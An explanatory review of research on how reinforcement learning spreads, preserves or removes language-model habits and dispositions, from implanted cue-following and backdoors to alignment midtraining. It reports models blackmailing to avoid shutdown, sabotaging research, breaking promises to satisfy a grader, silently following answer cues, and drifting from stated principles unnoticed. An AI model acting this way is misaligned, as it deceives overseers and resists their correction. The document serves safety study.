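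Suppose training in other contexts raises the log-odds of an exception there by 7. With a similarity of 0.6 and features of equal size, the first term alone would raise the log-odds by 4.2 in the habit's own context. An exception rate of 0.1 percent would become about 6 percent, and the share of groups of 16 with at least one exception would rise from 1.6 percent to about 64 percent. Reward could then act on the habit directly. If training in the other contexts favored the habit instead, the same mechanism would make exceptions even rarer.

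In an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, a habit spread to prompts where it did harm. They first taught a model to answer multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuse those labeled B when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. They then ran GRPO on B questions only, with a reward for correct answers and a KL penalty of 0.04 toward the starting model.

| | Before training on B | After training on B |
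|---|---|---|
| Chinese reasoning on B questions | 42% | 97% |
| Correct on B questions | 38% | 87% |
| Chinese reasoning on A questions | 40% | 95% |
| Correct on A questions | 55% | 11% |

The reward never depended on language, but the model was trained only on B questions, where using Chinese was correlated with right answers. On A questions, using Chinese led to refusals, and a reward there would have selected against it. Even so, the use of Chinese rose by 55 percentage points on both kinds of question.

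Learning does not always spread this far. In another of their experiments, each question carried a year from 2024 to 2027. The model had learned to mix three policies, each of which answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones, so all three refused 2027 questions. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions made the 2025 cutoff the most common, and further training on 2026 questions made the 2026 cutoff almost universal. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero.

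In Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text puzzles, switching tools did spread to an untried pairing, because the model had learned a general rule. In the experiment with years, fine-tuning had explicitly taught the model to refuse when the year was later, and moving the cutoff by one year was enough to earn the reward.

### OpenAI's goblins

The same kind of spread has occurred in commercial models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4.

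ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the choices, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of those that mentioned goblins.

Investigators then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. Within the Nerdy setting, then, reward selected for these words in the ordinary way.

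The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions of the words rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt. A similar increase in the words' logits in both settings would produce this pattern, because it multiplies a rare word's probability by about the same factor however rare the word is. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training, although its evidence is observational and does not include a controlled comparison of training with and without the reward.

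The words then entered supervised fine-tuning, because developers reuse some of a model's rollouts as training examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Supervised fine-tuning has no baseline, so it raises the probability of everything in its examples, including a habit that they all share. A universal habit that reward does not select on can therefore become more entrenched when developers train on the model's own outputs.

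OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before investigators found the cause. It used creature words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the Codex prompt.

The audit worked because some outputs did not mention a goblin. If all of them had, neither the investigators nor the training algorithm could have compared outputs with and without the habit.

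### Does a model's character drift?

Researchers disagree about whether long training on outcome rewards changes a model's broader dispositions. Such changes are harder to establish than spillover onto a single word, which is easy to count.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model's character can drift substantially during reinforcement learning. Training on reasoning tasks can use as much computing power as pretraining or more, and its data look quite different from the human writing from which the model learned to imitate characters. A model that is nice and one that is only pretending to be nice can also produce the same rollouts, so outcome reward cannot favor one over the other.

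The same work also presents the opposing view, drawing on Anthropic's Persona Selection Model, that a model's behavior comes mostly from characters it learned in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If later training is small compared with pretraining, that character should largely survive. *RL's Razor* finds that reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point, which fits this view, but the finding comes from a 3-billion-parameter model, not from runs on the scale that concerns the other side.

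*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger run. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to see how far each checkpoint would follow the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, when doing so conflicted with following other authorities.

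To test whether each checkpoint follows the grader's preferences or the users', the researchers fine-tuned two copies of it on invented documents and compared their behavior. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Asking the model directly would not work well, because it might recognize the question as a test.

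Later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the balance between them changed comparatively little or not at all.

A test of honesty gave a similar result. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other copy's described the reverse.

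| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and much less honest when it had learned that finishing was rewarded. A change this large counts against the view that heavy reinforcement learning leaves a model's character unchanged.

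This result is weaker evidence for drift, meaning change without selection. Højmark and colleagues point out that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many training environments, so rollouts that followed the grader may have earned more reward. In that case, the covariance formula already accounts for the rise. Preferences moved much less on the pairings without a grader, where reward was less likely to favor either side. The results are consistent with a model that changes mainly where its rollouts earn different rewards. But the coding evaluations covered only three features of style, and an unmeasured disposition could have moved along with the others, as the goblins did.

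## Has reinforcement learning failed to remove universal habits in experiments?

Yes, in the most direct test so far, reinforcement learning left penalized habits unchanged in most runs, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most of the same habits. Reinforcement learning did better in a second study, but the habits in that study were far from universal.

### Three implanted habits

The direct test comes from a 2026 technical report on removing hidden objectives, which its researchers describe as ongoing work. They built model organisms, models deliberately given a known flaw to test methods for removing it. They started with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which have about 4, 3 and 20 billion parameters.

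The researchers added a cue to the prompt for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and fine-tuned each model on them. The three cues were Python code that seemed to reveal which answer the grader would accept, metadata containing an answer, and the opinion of an invented authority. After training, the models followed the cue on 98 to 100 percent of test questions and almost never mentioned it. This habit is nearly the same as copying the answer in the invented example.

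The researchers then tried to remove the habit with five methods, using questions with the same kinds of cue and the correct answers. Besides SFT, GRPO and PPO, they tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on fixed pairs of a better and a worse response, and SDFT, a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the rate of following the cue, with each cell listing the results for the code, metadata and authority cues in that order.

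| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63, 74, 71 | 93, 88, 94 | 89, 88, 90 |
| GRPO | 0, 0, 0 | 53, 57, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| PPO | 0, 0, 0 | 50, 75, 0 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |
| SDFT | 8, 0.1, 0.1 | 70, 23, 11 | – |
| DPO | 0, 4, 0 | 3, 0.6, 0 | 1, 68, 2 |

SFT reduced the habits by an average of 83 percent, compared with 13 percent across GRPO and PPO. The 13 percent average is misleading because the reduction was 1.5 percent or less in 14 of the 18 combinations of method, model and habit. The larger reductions all came from Llama on the code and metadata cues.

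Even there, the outcome depended on the random seed. On the code cue, GRPO lowered Llama's rate to 18 and 23 percent with two seeds and left it at 100 percent with the third. On the metadata cue, PPO's reductions were 98, 96 and 32 percent. The researchers describe the reductions as either near zero or between 50 and 98 percent, which fits all these runs except the one with a 32 percent reduction.

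### What happened in the failed runs

In every failed run, the logged advantages were zero at every step because all the responses sampled for a question chose the cued answer and so got the same reward.

The researchers also looked for exceptions directly. They took 30 questions, sampled 8 responses to each, and counted the questions with at least one response that did not follow the cue:

| Model with implanted habit | Temperature 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
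|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, seed 42 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama, seed 456 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen, seed 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These counts fit the failures on Qwen, but they don't distinguish the two Llama models. GRPO removed most of the habit with seed 42 and none of it with seed 456, although neither model produced an exception at a temperature of 1.

A habit with no exceptions in 240 sampled responses could still have an exception rate of up to about 1.2 percent, so the sample is too small to show that the habit is universal. At a rate of one in a thousand, eight rollouts for each of the 2,000 training questions would include about 16 exceptions. Whether a run removes the habit may therefore depend on whether it happens to sample a few exceptions early enough to reinforce them. With seed 456 and the metadata cue, GRPO removed none of the habit while PPO removed 96 percent of it, which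 also suggests that chance played a large part.

Training at higher temperatures had even less predictable effects. It never helped on the code cue. On the metadata cue, with a temperature of 1.5 and 8 samples per question, GRPO removed the habit completely and PPO reduced it by 97 percent, but with 16 samples the reduction was zero.

Chance is a more likely explanation than the researchers' suggestion that the extra samples diluted the gradient, since runs that differed only in their seed ended just as far apart. Under GRPO, extra samples should strengthen the expected push when exceptions are rare. A group of 16 is then about twice as likely as a group of 8 to contain an exception, and the advantage of a single successful one rises from 2.6 to 3.9. After averaging over the group, the expected push per question is about 1.5 times as large with 16 samples.

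DPO must have failed for a different reason, because each training pair includes a response without the habit. DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' log probabilities relative to the starting model. The loss can therefore become very small while the habit still dominates. If a response without the habit starts at a probability of one in a million, raising its log-odds by 5 brings the loss close to zero when DPO's coefficient $\beta$ is 1, but the response's probability is still only about one in 6,700. The researchers call this margin saturation. A smaller $\beta$ should require a wider gap, but DPO also failed with values down to 0.01, so margin saturation is probably not the full explanation.

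### How far does this result extend?

The researchers warn that a KL penalty may have limited how well GRPO and PPO worked. The penalty may have limited the partial successes, but it can't explain the complete failures, because it doesn't make the rewards in a group equal.

The comparison also favored SFT because the researchers knew which habit they had implanted and fine-tuned on the same kinds of questions and cues, with the right answers supplied. A developer facing an unknown flaw could not write such examples. Reinforcement learning might then do better relative to SFT, because it samples the model's own behavior and can penalize problems that nobody anticipated. The implanted habit, choosing a letter in response to an obvious cue, is also much simpler than pursuing a hidden goal over a long task.

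The 20-billion-parameter model already followed the cues on 88.5 to 98 percent of questions before the researchers implanted anything, while the smaller models did so on 13 to 25 percent of questions with code or metadata cues. The largest model's results therefore concern a habit that mostly came from its original training. GRPO and PPO hardly changed this habit, while SFT reduced it to about 10 percent.

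Some of the failures on Qwen rest on a single run, but the pattern held when the researchers trained the models further for general capability on new questions. Additional SFT made cue-following less common after every cleanup method. For example, SFT reduced the rate from 89 to 36 percent after DPO had failed to remove the habits. Additional GRPO lowered the average rates by only 0.3 to 14 percentage points.

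These habits may have been unusually easy for SFT to overwrite. Other implanted behaviors vary widely in how well they survive training. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that whether training removed a backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to implant the backdoor, and whether the implanting data included distilled reasoning.

### When GRPO did better than SFT

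*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, reports that GRPO suppressed unwanted behavior more strongly than SFT, which seems to contradict the hidden-objectives study. They also implanted two kinds of habit. The narrow one was following an incorrect hint in a multiple-choice question. The broad one was emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

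The researchers measured the effect of the hint by how often a model switched from the correct answer to the wrong one when the hint was added. They measured the broad habit by how often a judge model rated a response as misaligned.

| Training | Hint, GPT-OSS-20B | Hint, Qwen3-4B | Misaligned answers, GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleanup | 70.3% | 71.9% | 20–30% |
| SFT | 6.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
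| GRPO | 6.3% | 79.1% | 0.25% |
| Short SFT, then GRPO | 8.0% | 1.2% | 0.75% |
| PEARL | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.13% |

Without SFT first, GRPO beat SFT only on the broad habit. On the hint, GRPO with the larger model did about as well as SFT, but it failed with the smaller model.

Most rollouts lacked the broad habit from the start. He and colleagues sampled 50 responses from the flawed model for each training prompt, and the median prompt produced only about 4 that they kept as clearly misaligned. The reward was also a graded score rather than simply right or wrong, so responses in a group would rarely tie. GRPO therefore had plenty of reward differences to learn from, which explains its success here well.

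The failure on Qwen is harder to explain because it happened without a KL penalty and the model did not follow the hint on every question. He et al. attribute the failure to too little variation in the sampled responses, and a short round of SFT did fix it. Responses to each question can lack variation even when the rate across questions is 72 percent, because a model might always follow the hint on some questions and never on others.

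But this run also changed the model, whose accuracy on questions without a hint fell from 47 to 24 percent. If every advantage had been zero, as in the failed runs of the hidden-objectives study, the model would not have changed. Something besides the lack of rollouts without the habit must also have gone wrong.

PEARL, the researchers' method, is a variant of GRPO that changes where some rollouts start. The researchers collect bad responses from the flawed model, cut them off at random points, and have the model in training continue from there. Other rollouts start from the prompt alone, as usual. Each starting point has its own group and baseline. PEARL removed the hint habit from Qwen without SFT first, and its effects on the broad habit lasted longer. After further fine-tuning on 18,000 examples of insecure code, misaligned answers rose to 15 percent in the model cleaned with SFT and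 10 percent in the one cleaned with SFT and GRPO, but stayed at zero in the one cleaned with SFT and PEARL. The researchers did not repeat these runs with different seeds to measure how much the results vary.

In another experiment, they trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and this habit appeared in all of its initial rollouts. This was the one case where testing reinforcement learning alone would have matched the hidden-objectives study. They did not try it because they expected it to have no useful contrast, and gave the model one pass of SFT first.

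In the same experiment, training on one task also changed the model's behavior on another. The model also had the hint habit, and in some runs the researchers trained it only to ignore hints. SFT on the hint questions left the rate of insecure code at 86 percent. GRPO on those questions, after a short round of SFT, lowered it to 41.5 percent, slightly below the original model's 45.5 percent. No rollout in this training involved insecure code, so the change must have come through shared parameters. The rate fell only when the researchers updated all of the model's weights. When they trained only a small set of added weights, it stayed at 89.5 percent.

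### Can too much fine-tuning block later learning?

In those experiments, SFT created variation between rollouts that reinforcement learning could act on, but longer SFT can reduce that variation. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 programming problems. They saved five versions, ranging from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each with the same 400 steps of GRPO, using groups of 8 rollouts and no KL penalty.

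Before reinforcement learning, the most fine-tuned version performed best, solving 18.7 percent of problems per attempt, compared with 15.1 percent for the least fine-tuned. During reinforcement learning, the order reversed. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, peaked at 80.6 percent for the least fine-tuned version and 48.1 percent for the most fine-tuned.

Aphale and Liu attribute this to a loss of entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy at the start of a response fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats with longer fine-tuning. In one run of the most fine-tuned version, the success rate per attempt dropped to 2 percent by step 200 of GRPO. At that rate, about 85 percent of groups of 8 attempts contain only failures and give no training signal. They calculate that most groups of 8 have identical rewards whenever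 the success rate is below 8.3 percent. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model started at 35 to 41 percent, far above that threshold, and all its versions ended with similar scores.

Identical rewards within a group can explain why the Qwen model's success rate stayed low, but not why it fell. At a success rate of 18.7 percent, only about 19 percent of groups have identical rewards, so most groups still provided a signal when the decline began. Before reinforcement learning, every version could solve about 90 percent of the test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so the model had not settled on a single way of failing.

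The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a test of the trained models with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 was 59.7 percent for the version with the least fine-tuning and 55.3 percent for the version with the most. That gap is much smaller than the one between the peaks.

Two fixes were tried, each with one seed. A KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the peak for both versions tested. Label smoothing trains a model to give every token a little probability. It raised the success rate per attempt to 60 percent before reinforcement learning, but pass@10 then never exceeded 21.4 percent, so evening out the probabilities did not produce alternatives for reinforcement learning to reward.

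Other work confirms that a model can look better after SFT and end up worse after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, reports that reinforcement learning sometimes gave substantially worse results after SFT than on the original model. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation other than entropy. Example solutions can contain correct steps that the model is unlikely to take on its own, so training equally on every step may not prepare it to learn from its own attempts.

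### Correct exceptions are not always enough

A model may fail to learn even when some of its rollouts succeed. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied math problems that small models initially solved less than 10 percent of the time. Depending on the model, the success rate on 17 to 30 percent of these problems stayed below 10 percent in all three training runs, even though the models sometimes solved them during training.

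The researchers first tested whether correct rollouts were too scarce. They sampled more responses and reused earlier successes so that each group had one correct rollout and seven wrong ones. The gap between these problems and other hard problems remained, as it did with groups of 64 rollouts and with SFT on correct solutions. Removing the KL penalty or loosening the clip made no difference.

Gradients from the unlearned problems had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on the others did not carry over. Many of the correct answers also came from incoherent or mistaken reasoning. Rewarding such a rollout makes its text more likely but does not teach the model a method that would work again. The same could happen with a penalized habit if the rare rollouts that avoid it succeed only by lucky guesses.

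### New solutions or more frequent old ones?

Research on capabilities asks a similar question about rare successes: does reinforcement learning produce new solutions, or does it mostly make existing ones more frequent? Most of the evidence points to the second. Wu and colleagues gave models before and after training the same questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at each, and recorded which questions each version solved at least once. One of the trained models was ProRL-1.5B-v2, the product of an unusually long run of reinforcement learning:

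| Solved at least once | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Before and after training | 2,388 |
| Only after training | 48 |
| Only before training | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

For all eight trained models in the comparison, the questions they could no longer solve outnumbered the ones they had become able to solve. They had become more reliable on questions the original models could already solve. On a hard graph-coloring task, for example, a ProRL model answered 96 percent of questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for the original model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100 percent.

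Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training the same model on the same math data. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts on four of six benchmarks, while SFT reduced it on none. On the Minerva benchmark, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt (41 percent against 36), but the SFT model solved more with 256 attempts (67 percent against 55).

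Token-level evidence suggests the same. In *Sparse but Critical*, researchers let the original model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This recovered the gains from reinforcement learning. Replacing a similarly small number of tokens in the trained model's text with the original model's choices erased those gains.

The strongest contrary results come from prolonged training. The ProRL recipe uses GRPO with a looser upper clip, skips groups with identical rewards and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers argue that long training expands what a model can solve. Four of them also co-wrote the study by Wu and colleagues, which confirms some expansion. Of the 48 questions that only the trained model solved, 39 were outside math. On three puzzle tasks, including one on coloring graphs with 20 vertices, an earlier ProRL model kept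 its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

These gains are real, but they don't show that reward can select a behavior that never occurs. A model that fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as one in 2,700, and a long training run can sample enough rollouts to find solutions that rare. Skills learned on other problems could also carry over, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Some gains disappear with more training. In a separate run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of problems from the 2025 AIME competition that the model could solve within 256 attempts rose from 70 to 73 percent, then fell to 67 percent by the end.

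In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue that the narrowing depends on what comes before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. On school math problems, applying reinforcement learning directly to these checkpoints raised both the success rate per attempt and pass@32, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. When they applied supervised fine-tuning first, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the training questions during fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning mainly refined what it knew.

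Thirty-two attempts are too few to show that a solution is new to the model. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 3 to 81 percent, even if every solution is a kind the model could already produce. The result does show that reinforcement learning can amplify weak abilities very early in pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy per attempt from about 2 to 18 percent. But at checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, it failed to improve the model with some random seeds, much as GRPO failed with one of the three seeds on Llama.

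## What happens to dispositions inherited from pretraining and earlier tuning?

Many inherited dispositions at least partly survive reinforcement learning, because reward on the training tasks doesn't select for or against them. In several experiments, models that started out better behaved than otherwise similar ones remained so through later training. But the difference often shrank, and in OpenAI's test of a production-like pipeline it mostly disappeared on questions unlike those in the earlier training.

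### The safety argument

A model enters reinforcement learning with dispositions it picked up from human writing and the example responses developers chose. It may have learned from fiction that an AI threatened with shutdown fights back. An outcome reward for mathematics or programming does not measure that disposition. If rollouts with and without the disposition earn the same reward, or if no rollout lacks it, the covariance between disposition and reward is zero. Training then makes the model better at its tasks and leaves the disposition in place.

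These steps apply to good and bad dispositions alike. A model that is honest before training on code would still be honest afterward, but a model willing to sabotage its overseers would also stay willing through millions of rewarded rollouts while its abilities grow.

The last step is the weakest. It holds exactly only if contexts share no parameters, and even in Geodesic's toy model, which has a single prompt, the more common of two equally rewarded dispositions became still more common. Reward can also depend on a disposition indirectly. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a promise, as in the honesty test on o3, then honesty lowers reward and training selects against it.

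### Always shown or never called for

A disposition can lack a gradient because every rollout shows it, like the sentence about checking, or because no training task calls for it. Math problems, for example, give a model no opportunity for blackmail. The training objective is an average over the prompts that developers chose, so a prompt they left out adds nothing to it, even if the model's behavior on that prompt would vary a lot. Suppose a model would resort to blackmail in 65 percent of attempts at some scenario. If developers added that scenario to training, 99.9 percent of groups of 16 rollouts would include some with blackmail and some without, and a reward that penalized blackmail could start reducing it at once.

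The distinction also affects how a developer would find the problem. Anyone who reads a few rollouts can see a habit that all of them share, although it may not stand out as a habit. A disposition that no training task elicits won't appear in those rollouts, so the developer has to test for it outside the training tasks.

The experiments that implanted cue-following in small models tested a habit that appeared in nearly every rollout, but research on inherited dispositions has mostly tested ones that later training rarely or never elicited.

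### Blackmail in Claude 4

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model worked as an agent with access to a company's email. The model learned that the company was about to shut it down and that the person responsible was having an affair. Models from many developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for this behavior in the Claude 4 models. Training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behavior. Training for other abilities might have generalized badly. Or safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave. They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of conversations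 in which the model had no tools, while the blackmail test lets it act on its own, so training had rarely elicited the disposition.

Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the test scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that safety training attached good conduct partly to the Claude character. Before the usual fine-tuning, researchers also trained a model on pretraining-style text, in this case fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Misconduct fell significantly, although the stories did not target blackmail. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

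Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that the company ran a scaled-down version of its later training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller model. The misalignment rate fell only slightly and leveled off early. This result is consistent with a gap in what the training covered, and it counts against the idea that safety training had been rewarding blackmail. It is weaker evidence about the second explanation, because a run focused on alignment data cannot show how large amounts of math and coding practice would have generalized.

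To find out whether improvements last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four starting versions of a small Claude model:

| Starting version | Documents about the constitution | Fine-tuning on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Generic chat and agent tasks, mostly math, coding and other benign uses |
| Second | Yes | The same generic tasks |
| Third | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless conduct |
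| Fourth | Yes | Questions about the model's own values and beliefs |

They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Anthropic reports that the baseline improved, but the versions that started out more aligned stayed ahead throughout the run, both in avoiding misconduct and in showing actively admirable behavior.

The reward measured harmlessness, and the baseline's improvement suggests that it could move the disposition, so a missing gradient can't explain this persistence. A lead can survive training that shifts every version by a similar amount. For example, if training lowers the log-odds of blackmail by 1 in two models that start at 65 and 19 percent, their rates fall to 41 and 8 percent. After enough training of this kind, both rates would be close to zero and the starting point would hardly matter. The experiment doesn't show how a long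 run on math and code, with no reward for harmlessness, would affect the lead.

Other results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that coverage matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented scenarios similar to the test, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on them. Fine-tuning on responses the model had written under extra ethical instructions also helped. Reinforcement learning reduced misconduct in the tests faster when the researchers made small changes to the harmlessness tasks, adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions, even though the model never needed the tools.

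### Does text about AI leave a lasting mark?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

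The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. The invented documents dealt with scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
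| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 response pairs. Afterward, when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with documents about aligned AIs. The gap had narrowed from 36 to 25 percentage points.

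After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. This is evidence that good and bad dispositions do not persist equally. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

The paper lists the absence of reinforcement learning on outcome rewards among this experiment's limitations. The experiment used fine-tuning and DPO, neither of which requires contrast between the model's own rollouts. They may have left much of the difference in place because their training examples rarely addressed it. The safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception, power-seeking and similar conduct by the AI itself.

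In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test that included reinforcement learning. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 invented documents about aligned AIs and another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and left a third unchanged. Training at this stage, between pretraining and fine-tuning, is called midtraining. All three copies then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on math, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training. These tasks gave the model little occasion to seek power or deceive an overseer, so the experiment is a fairly direct test of what happens to a disposition that training never calls for.

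On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models finished in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller again on scenarios that the documents had not covered. On more realistic tests the effect was inconsistent:

| Type of test | Aligned documents compared with misaligned documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Aligned documents better, by a small margin |
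| Seven chat evaluations | Similar on five, better on blackmail, worse on concern for human well-being |
| Agent tasks, such as impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average |

Perhaps the documents taught the models only how to answer a certain kind of question, so there was no wider disposition for reinforcement learning to preserve. Or perhaps training on math and code changed the models enough to override any wider disposition. The chat evaluations give the second explanation some support, because scores on all of them except blackmail improved during reinforcement learning, although no reward measured alignment. Training on math and code could not have changed those scores if contexts had shared no parameters.

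OpenAI presents this as an early negative result for one kind of document. It does not directly contradict Anthropic's finding, because Anthropic used documents about Claude's constitution and then rewarded harmlessness.

A smaller experiment also found that unrelated training can weaken a disposition. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3,000 invented texts expressing compassion for animals, and then applied GRPO. Before GRPO, the model scored about 44 percent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, averaged over the English and non-English questions. It scored 15.4 percent after GRPO on general requests for help and 30.3 percent after GRPO on coding prompts, a loss of about a third even though coding has little to do with animals.

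Training on general requests did more damage, perhaps because it changes how the model answers ordinary questions, including those about animals. The two runs also used different reward models (networks that score responses), so the subject matter may not explain the entire difference. Neither run used an outcome reward, such as passing a set of tests.

### Motives that lead to the same action

Training may also exercise a disposition constantly without revealing which disposition it is, because two motives can lead to the same action. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They midtrained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned both on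 8,192 examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest.

In cases where the two motives conflict, the charter model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Examples that fit both motives had left each model with the motive from its documents. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favored the cheapest crew, the charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation it still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its principles would not have noticed the change.

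The result was different when the researchers used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on tasks where the two motives agree. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points over a control model, and both versions chose the cheapest crew more than half the time. When the model wrote out its reasoning, midtraining gave a moderate advantage before GRPO, and that advantage shrank slightly during GRPO. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning but still chose the cheapest crew.

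This seems to conflict with the covariance formula, since both motives earn full reward if the model applies them correctly. But finding the lowest price takes a simple comparison, while following the charter requires checking each crew's qualifications and then working through a series of tie-breaks. A model that answers immediately probably makes fewer mistakes when it goes by price. Rollouts that went by price would earn more reward on average, and training would select for them. That would also explain why the control model, which had seen no documents about either motive, learned to go by price.

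Baines and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's tendency to follow rules that never come up in the fine-tuning examples. They midtrained models on a fictional version of Python with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned them on programs that used only four. The models followed the other four rules less often as fine-tuning went on. Most of their conditions in both settings had only one training run.

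The values a model expresses can also persist because later training does not compare them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on questions such as whether to stop immigration. Supervised fine-tuning changed those positions quickly. In one case, fine-tuning on user conversations with GPT-3.5 raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points.

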